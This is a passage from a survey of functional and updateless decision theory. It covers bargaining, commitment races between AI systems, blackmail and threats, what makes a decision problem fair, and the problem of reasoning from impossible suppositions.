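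Wei Dai replied that he had been thinking about such problems on and off since 2009 and couldn't generalize Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic difficulty he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties a solution should have and had not derived one.

His rule also depends on knowing what is fair. An even split is the obvious candidate when the players are in identical positions, but in many bargains they are not. A critic noted that an opponent could use the same trick in reverse, by checking which split the agent considers fair and penalizing it if the opponent disagrees. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently capable agents to play in a way that gives neither a reason to outwit the other. The critic thought he was already assuming a view of fairness that other capable agents might not share.

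Small disagreements at least waste little money under Yudkowsky's rule. Suppose two players are splitting $10. If one thinks $5 each is fair and the other insists on $6, the first agrees about five times in six. On average, the second gets $5 and the first gets $3.33, so together they waste $1.67. If both instead wrote down the share they thought fair, their claims would total $11 and they would waste all $10.

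### Commitment races

The human in the number game does well because she settles on 9 without waiting to learn what the agent will write. If both players see this advantage, each will want to settle first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this can end in disaster. He was concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose, such as whether somebody created those options out of malice. An agent like this makes threats when it expects them to work and gives in to threats it believes. So in Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

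Committing first mainly means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, rather than committing earlier in time. An agent may learn of that commitment just by thinking about the other agent, so both are under pressure to commit while they still know very little. Kokotajlo compared adopting UDT to making a great many commitments at once. He had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had no way of binding himself.

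*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two well-meaning AI systems each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing $10 and B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $6.67 and B $3.33, two thirds of the most each could get. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands total $11.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

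Two parties can also clash without disagreeing about fairness. Anthony DiGiovanni gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written in 2026 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. Each of two AIs can lock its successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out.

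Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents who saw this coming would be pushed by the race to commit earlier than they would if they could all agree to wait, although they would weigh the risk of committing too early against the risk of committing too late. A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* showed how hard it is to reason one's way out. An agent that swerves for a driver who never swerves gives its opponents a reason to become such drivers. But if it doesn't swerve for them, it is one of them, and it will crash when it meets another.

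Another commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. If a driver puts on a blindfold, her opponent gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. Kokotajlo thought that this changed the race to commit but didn't end it, because putting on a blindfold in effect commits a driver to acting on what she already believes. Each driver may believe that the other will probably swerve.

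### A blackmailer who ignores refusals

In the mechanical blackmail case, an agent should refuse to pay unless more than one refuser in a thousand gets a letter anyway. That calculation treats the number of blackmailers who ignore their predictions as fixed. But a blackmailer might *decide* to ignore her prediction because she expects a victim who can't deter her to pay.

Suppose the agent refuses blackmailers who consult a prediction but pays any who have committed to making the threat regardless of the prediction. Each decision looks sensible on its own, since refusing has no effect on a committed blackmailer. But then every blackmailer has a reason to commit, and the agent ends up paying them all. One LessWrong commenter suggested paying only those who would have made the threat even to someone certain to refuse, and who did not become that way to exploit this exception. In FDT's terms,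 the agent should refuse if the commitment itself depends on her policy.

The blackmailer takes a large risk by committing. If a fraction *g* of her victims pay, she averages $1,000 × *g* − $1,000,000 × (1 − *g*), so she profits only if more than 99.9% of them pay. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail, she demands $100 million and carrying out the threat costs her $150 million, so she profits if more than 60% pay. Refusers are therefore much better protected when carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer far more than she demands than when the two amounts are close.

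None of this helps if a blackmailer commits without considering what her victims will do. The writer Stuart Armstrong reported a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each loses 100 units of utility if it becomes public. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet. The baron considers four rules: always reveal it, never reveal it, reveal it only if she pays, and reveal it only if she doesn't. For each rule, he works out how she would respond if she took that rule as given. Only the last one earns him anything, so he adopts it and she pays. He loses nothing by making the threat, however awful it would be for him to carry out, because her payment means he never has to.

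Readers asked why the countess couldn't commit to refusing before the blackmailer made his own commitment. A commenter who corrected Armstrong's account of the workshop said the model shows only that a countess designed in a certain way can be blackmailed. If she settled on never paying and he took that as given, his best rule would be to keep quiet. The model's result depends on one of them treating the other's rule as fixed, and they can't both do so. If neither does, he may carry out the threat against a countess who was never going to pay. Kokotajlo granted that nobody can exploit an agent who never gives in to threats, but noted that others may still hurt it. Another commenter added that a blackmailer who carries out a threat at a loss needn't be stupid, since the commitment may have looked worthwhile at the time.

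### What makes something a threat?

Agents who refuse threats still want to trade, so they need to distinguish threats from offers. Vladimir Nesov started from the usual distinction, which compares the victim's options with the default, or what would have happened if the other party had done nothing. A blackmailer leaves her victim two options that are both worse for him than the default, while a trader offers something better. But the default is no longer possible once the blackmailer has acted, and Nesov asked why an impossible outcome should affect the choice. Without a default, someone could claim that not blowing up a car is a gift to its owner.

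Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is just a label for situations in which people intuitively feel they should refuse. If so, the advice "don't give in to blackmail" is useless, because a person has to decide whether to refuse before knowing whether it applies. A commenter suggested that people refuse blackmail to encourage others to trade with them and discourage others from threatening them. Nesov replied that this restates the decision without explaining which property of the situation justifies it.

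An FDT agent can distinguish threats from offers a little better by comparing what happens if her function outputs "accept" with what happens if it outputs "refuse". In mechanical blackmail, a refuser usually gets no letter and keeps her $1,000, so the letter is a threat. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a refuser usually stays in the desert, so the driver has made her an offer. This test needs no notion of a default, and it explains why FDT recommends paying the driver but not the blackmailer. But she has to do the whole FDT calculation to apply the test, so Nesov is still right that the label adds nothing.

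Under this test, the human's 9 in the number game is a threat if she would have written 5 for an agent that refuses. If she would have written 9 anyway, the remaining $1 is an offer. Taking the $1 leaves the agent $1 better off than not playing and $4 worse off than an even split.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had drawn the line differently in 1984. On his definition, someone who says "I shall do X unless you do Y" is making a threat if doing X would be worse for both people, and only giving a warning if it would be worse for the listener alone. This correctly classifies the blackmailer's demand as a threat, since publishing would cost her $1,000,000, and it doesn't count a shopkeeper's refusal to sell below cost as one. In the number game, however, both players are making threats. A human who sticks to 9 against an agent that writes 5 gives up the $5 she could have had, and an agent that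 sticks to 5 against her 9 gives up $1. A rule of refusing threats therefore can't settle which of them should yield.

Parfit also disagreed with the adherents about what to do when a threat comes anyway. He thought it could be rational to become someone who ignores threats, and that this would usually stop them. But if the other person forgot this and made one more threat, which he was certain to carry out, Parfit thought it would be irrational to ignore it. MacAskill later drew the same distinction between adopting a disposition and acting on it in the bomb case.

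### Which equilibrium are they in?

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. In the number game, every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. A theory that recommends the best reply to the other player's number therefore doesn't determine which pair the players will write.

In 2019 Demski argued that UDT makes this problem worse. A UDT agent has the advantage over an agent that updates, because it can settle on a policy and leave the other to adjust. But two UDT agents both choose their policies from their priors, before observing anything. Demski compared this to writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate. Other agents may also have to choose at the same time, but they can use past experience to guess what the other will do. A UDT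 agent can adopt a policy that uses experience, but it has to choose that policy before it has that experience, and a policy is harder to choose than a single action.

Exact copies avoid the difficulty, since each can treat the other's choice as its own and both will write 5. Demski was concerned with agents whose priors differ. People's beliefs tend to agree because they have all learned from the same world. UDT agents set aside what they have learned when they choose, so they lose much of what would have made their expectations match. An agent whose prior favours an even split may then meet one whose prior favours a split of 6 and 4.

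Some programs can cooperate without any shared history. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Demski thought that even FairBot was in effect learning, because one can calculate what it does by imagining a series of rounds in which it cooperates until the other player defects, and then always defects. But by the folk theorem, repeated games have a huge number of equilibria, including very bad ones. If agents come to trust each other through something like repeated play, they can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

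Slepnev replied that no player is best at every multiplayer game, because a strategy's success depends on who else is playing. He said that UDT solves part of the problem and that researchers should try to extend that part. Another commenter explained that when a game has several equilibria, a player aiming for one will do badly against an opponent aiming for another. Demski answered that he wasn't asking for a strategy that always wins. An agent alone in an uncertain environment can at least work out what is best given its uncertainty. He wanted a theory that handles other agents in the same way, as part of the environment, and UDT didn't provide one.

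Yudkowsky's answer, that sufficiently intelligent agents will find a way to coordinate, depends partly on the assumption that greater intelligence makes coordination easier. Soto questions this assumption in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Greater intelligence helps an agent beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. More capable agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share. Which of these abilities grows faster is an empirical question, and neither side has evidence about it.

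### Commitments that stay open to revision

An agent that has to commit early could still leave itself a way to reconsider. The agents in *Open-minded updatelessness* revise their priors as new possibilities occur to them, and re-evaluate their commitments when they do. Suppose an AI commits to the Nash solution without having heard of any other, then meets a rival that uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It could then consider what it would have committed to if it had known about both.

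Soto objects that opponents may exploit whatever rule the agent uses for revising its policy. A defender replies that if the agent has specific reasons to expect exploitation, an open-minded policy can itself recommend that the agent stop revising. Without such reasons, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open will do harm. That is a reasonable default for an agent on its own, but in a commitment race both parties know that someone may be looking for a way to exploit them.

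Another researcher proposed a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ended, each party would confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had done. Two players who had written 5 and 6 would learn that their numbers clashed before either was bound. The researcher conceded that the delay could start new races. If one player is known to back down in a clash, the other has a strong reason to cause one.

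*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) offered a more confident solution ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It originally argued that an agent can easily resist influence from others by not simulating them until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining claim was that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the method can keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

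Safe Pareto improvements have a similar aim. They are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies the parties started with. Suppose two AIs would fight over a resource whenever their demands clashed, each would win half the time, and fighting would destroy half the resource. Each then expects a quarter of it from a clash. If they agree in advance to toss a coin instead of fighting, each expects half, and neither has to lower its demand. This works only if they keep bargaining as cautiously as they would if clashes still led to fights, because they will clash more often if the coin toss makes them bolder.

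DiGiovanni argues that such agreements can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. This avoids the main weakness in Yudkowsky's rule. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study versions in which the parties can verify afterward that everyone kept their commitments. They found efficient methods for some cases of deciding whether an improvement exists, and proved that other cases are computationally hard.

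An agent can still rule out these agreements by committing too early to something incompatible with them. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) therefore describes how to test AI models for signs that they would do this.

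## Unfair problems or an incomplete theory?

An agent that can simulate its predictor ends up with $1,000, and one that can simulate its human opponent ends up with $1. Some supporters of FDT think losing these problems doesn't count against it, because the problems are unfair. Others think the theory is incomplete, because nobody has worked out what would change if a mathematical function had a different output.

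### What makes a problem fair?

Causal decision theorists complained about unfairness before FDT existed. They argued that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that two-boxing is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always recommends the action that comes first alphabetically. The theory usually gives terrible advice, but its followers would do best in a problem where a mind reader paid them and punished everyone else.

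Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following evidential decision theory, or for what they would do in a different problem. They write that they know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically earns less than a rival, but admit that their definition is informal and that a formal one would let them test this claim more systematically.

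Yudkowsky and Soares describe one difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses and a causal agent might win, even though the outcome depends only on what each player does. They would compare Fiona's result with what a causal agent gets against a copy of *himself*, but they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another.

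*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a version with money. An agent may take one of two boxes. Omega works out which box a follower of some theory, such as FDT, would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent would enjoy owning it as much as $10. An FDT agent expects no money either way, so she takes the shiny box. Agents who follow other theories can work out her choice, take the plain box and get $1,000. Anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff, so the problem satisfies the informal definition even though Omega designed it to make FDT agents lose.

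### Omega simulates someone else

*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) makes the same point with a problem much closer to Newcomb's. Before the agent enters the room, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box, and nothing if it takes both. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent knows that her choice will match the simulation's, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent can work out that the simulation took one box, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000. If Omega simulated an FDT agent instead, an FDT agent in the room would likewise get $1,000 less than a causal agent.

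The post's other problem has ten boxes. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than choose all ten with equal probability, which gives her a 10% chance of winning. Because the boxes are then tied, the money is in box 1, as any other kind of agent can predict. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 0.1%.

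Some commenters called these problems unfair because the players have different information. A TDT agent can't rule out that it is the simulation, whereas the other players can. One commenter suggested that a TDT program could escape by carrying an irrelevant comment in its code. Because the simulated program lacked the comment, the TDT program would conclude that it was not the simulation and take both boxes. But a program that treats every trivial difference this way may defect against near-copies of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega could also simulate the program with the comment, and that program would then lose.

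Another commenter described a version in which Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a TDT agent, then fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The table shows what each kind of agent earns on average, assuming the other kind makes its usual choice.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $500,000 (usual choice) | $1,000 |
| Causal agent | $1,000,000 | $501,000 (usual choice) |

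Causal agents come out $1,000 ahead, but both kinds of agent would earn $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both. The causal agents make the worse choice but lose less than one would expect, because TDT agents keep box B full half the time. The commenter described these as problems in which "the best I can do is not necessarily the best anyone can do". Comparing agents' earnings therefore doesn't always show which of them chose well.

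*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* proposes a definition that reflects this, calling a problem "regret-free" if the agent doesn't wish that a delusion about her situation had led her to pick a luckier series of actions. The shiny-box problem counts as unfair. A version in which Omega predicts whoever is choosing counts as fair, and nobody gets more than $10 in it. However, the definition favors one kind of agent, because some problems that pass it still make other kinds of agent do systematically worse. If each agent instead applied its own version of the definition, a simple-minded agent could dismiss ordinary games as unfair to it.

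### Is agent simulates predictor fair?

Chris Leong asked other researchers whether Drescher's problem is fair. Arguably it is, because the predictor responds only to the action it expects and doesn't reward any style of reasoning for its own sake. An agent that takes one box after a short argument gets $1,000,000 whatever theory it follows.

One can also argue that the problem is unfair. Suppose two agents both take one box, the first immediately and the second after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The predictor may fill the box for the first agent and leave it empty for the second. They behave identically but receive different amounts, so the outcome doesn't depend only on behaviour. The predictor in Newcomb's problem makes mistakes too, but nothing connects her mistakes to how long the agent thinks.

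Slepnev leaned towards calling the problem unfair. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which he considered basically equivalent, but none covered ordinary programs with limited computing power. He left open whether a better definition could.

Jessica Taylor suggested imagining a long series of such problems, with a predictor that learns from the earlier rounds. It would eventually learn what the agent does, whatever the agent's code, so only the agent's policy would matter. This version looks fair, but it replaces Drescher's predictor, which reasons about the agent's theory, with one that has a record of the agent's choices.

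Wei Dai saw little use in the question. He considered a problem fair if it captures something about the real world, and he believed that Drescher had distilled this one from bargaining. He also saw no reason to exclude it if some theory could solve it without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected that no theory could. Wei Dai answered that if one theory did well here and another did well everywhere else, an agent could first identify the type of problem and then apply the right theory. Like policy selection, this works only if the agent can identify the problem quickly, because it loses the $1,000,000 if it thinks for too long.

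Calling a problem unfair also doesn't settle what an agent should do in it. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined a Newcomb's problem in which causal agents receive an extra $1 billion for taking part. That is unfair to everyone else, but a TDT agent should still take one box and leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Unfairness doesn't explain the disputes about transparent boxes, mechanical blackmail and MacAskill's bomb either. The payoffs in those cases depend on what the agent does or would do, so the cases are as fair as Newcomb's problem.

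### Reasoning from a false mathematical statement

Suppose an FDT agent is going to take one box. To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her function outputs "both boxes" on inputs for which it outputs "one box". The function's definition determines its output, so this is as impossible as 2 + 2 equalling 5. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from something impossible a "counterpossible". Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek also treats this lack as a challenge to FDT, separate from its counterintuitive verdicts.

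Ordinary logic gives no guidance, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. The sum is really 7336, so 7336 = 7337. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. It follows that an empty box contains $1,000,000, and also that a full box contains nothing.

Probability also doesn't help an agent who is certain of her output. She gives every other output a probability of zero, so conditioning on any of them with the usual formula would require dividing by zero.

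People nevertheless seem able to reason about such things. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. People can easily imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and their reasoning would still seem sound after someone had proved the claim false. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from such abilities that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. They add that an FDT agent doesn't need to handle every impossible supposition, only questions such as how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. That is a smaller task, but adherents disagree about this very question in agent simulates predictor.

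### Spurious proofs

A proof-based agent searches for proofs instead of imagining impossible worlds. Soares and Fallenstein show what can go wrong when the same search analyses some other program. The program can output High, Med or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, but it contains a single instruction, to output Low. High would obviously have been the best choice. The search may proceed as follows:

1. It looks for a way to get 3 and happens to consider Med first.
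2. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Med, since it always outputs Low.
3. Because the first half is false, Peano arithmetic also proves "if the program outputs Med, it gets 3".
4. The search stops there and returns Med as the best choice.

Any statement about what would happen if the program chose High can be proved in the same way, including that it would get 1. A search that considered High before Med would give the right answer, but only by luck. Soares and Fallenstein also ask whether such a simple program, or a rock with "Low" written on it, counts as an agent.

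The search is more reliable when an agent uses it to choose its own action, because a misleading proof about itself can't lead the agent to a worse outcome. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the agent would not take some action. Peano arithmetic would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent looks for the best outcome first, so it would take that action unless it had already found another one that provably leads to the best outcome. But if it took that action, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false, which it doesn't do. So the agent must take the other action, which gets it the best outcome.

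This protection depends on how the agent searches. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes how an agent can trap itself by becoming certain of its action too early. The usual example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the agent acts on the first proof it finds that puts a value on both options, and it first proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. The agent takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. So the whole statement is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable.

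Searching for the best outcome first avoids this trap, but it requires the agent to know whether a proof exists, which no program can determine in every case. The method also doesn't cover outcomes that depend on chance or help an agent that simulates its predictor. In LaVictoire's model, that agent acts on the true statement that taking both boxes yields $1,000, but still gets less than an agent that takes one box.

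### One story, two diagrams

With a diagram, the agent doesn't need these proofs, but someone has to decide where the arrows go. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives two diagrams of a Prisoner's Dilemma between agents with identical source code. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

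Both diagrams describe the same machines running the same code. In one, the node for the agent's policy stands for the program compiled on her own machine. The shared source code explains why her policy matches her opponent's, but changing her policy doesn't change the opponent's. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, she earns 2*p* by cooperating and 2*p* + 1 by defecting, so she defects. In the other, the node stands for how the code compiles everywhere, and an arrow runs from it to the opponent's policy. She then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates.

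Causal decision theorists would draw the first diagram and functional decision theorists the second. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, two functional decision theorists can disagree in the same way about whether to draw an arrow from the agent's function to the forecast. In principle, researchers can test a causal arrow by randomly assigning actions to similar agents. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows a comparable test for logical arrows, so the two theorists can't settle their disagreement by experiment.

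*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes decision theorists for often treating causal diagrams as rough aids to thought instead of formal mathematical objects. It proposes using structural equations, which express each quantity as a function of its causes. If both adherents wrote an equation for the forecast, their disagreement would be explicit, but they would still have to decide which equation was right.

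MacDermott and colleagues also separate two differences between FDT and causal decision theory. FDT chooses policies without updating, and it uses logical arrows as well as causal ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies needs the logical arrows. With transparent boxes, choosing policies without updating is enough, because the agent's policy already influences the prediction causally. An account of logical counterfactuals would therefore not settle whether to leave the $1,000 beside a full box, or whether to refuse a blackmailer who has studied the agent's policy, because those disputes are about whether to update. The lack of such an account matters more when the agent has calculated the forecast, or when the coin is a digit of pi.

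They suggest that an evidential theory that ranks policies without updating is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only ordinary probabilities. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, though, such an agent would still have to choose its policy before calculating the predictor's forecast, so there is still the question of when it should stop calculating.

### Attempts to supply the missing account

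David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the standard account of ordinary counterfactuals. Roughly, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and every claim of this form counts as true. An FDT agent could then conclude both that box B would be full if it took two boxes and that box B would be empty if it did. Logicians are still working on alternatives, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). One LessWrong critic argued that even a logic allowing exactly the inferences people find intuitive would not be enough for FDT. That seems right for the contested cases, where people's intuitions differ.

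Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to avoid the contradiction by imagining a slightly different agent, whose past leads her to make the choice that the actual agent doesn't make. In Newcomb's problem, this changes the person whom the predictor studied, and therefore the forecast. But it doesn't change a twin who runs the same program on the other side of the universe, so one still has to decide whether to change the twin too. Yudkowsky and Soares ran into a similar difficulty when they considered an agent who imagines using a different decision function. To keep the predictions accurate, she must also imagine that everyone who predicted her actual function got the other function's output, which is another counterpossible.

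In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a researcher called Nisan tried to build counterfactuals from a logical inductor. As with policy selection, relying on the inductor's early beliefs lets the agent take one box from a slow predictor. But here she also gives up everything the inductor learns later. Suppose taking both boxes earns a large bonus on certain days, which only a later calculation can identify. An agent who relies on early beliefs can't tell which days those are.

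Nisan wanted to combine early ignorance of the agent's action with later knowledge of everything else. The proposal constructs a variable that reveals nothing about the action, according to the early beliefs, while keeping as much of the later knowledge as possible. The agent then estimates the payoff of each action given this variable. Nisan later warned that the article has major flaws. The theorem and examples work only with a different measure of how much knowledge the variable keeps, and they depend heavily on which later facts someone chooses to give the agent.

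*Operationalizing FDT* includes a newer proposal that doesn't need an ignorant early stage. It would draw the diagram's arrows using algorithmic mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing shortens the description of another. The proposal applies this measure to heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical statement plausible without proving it. Its main advantage is that it can define the diagram even when the agent already knows all the facts, as she does after simulating her predictor. Its author still wanted to check that the diagrams match intuitions about what depends on what. That check would be useful for calculators and twins, but less useful for Drescher's predictor, because adherents' intuitions about that case conflict.
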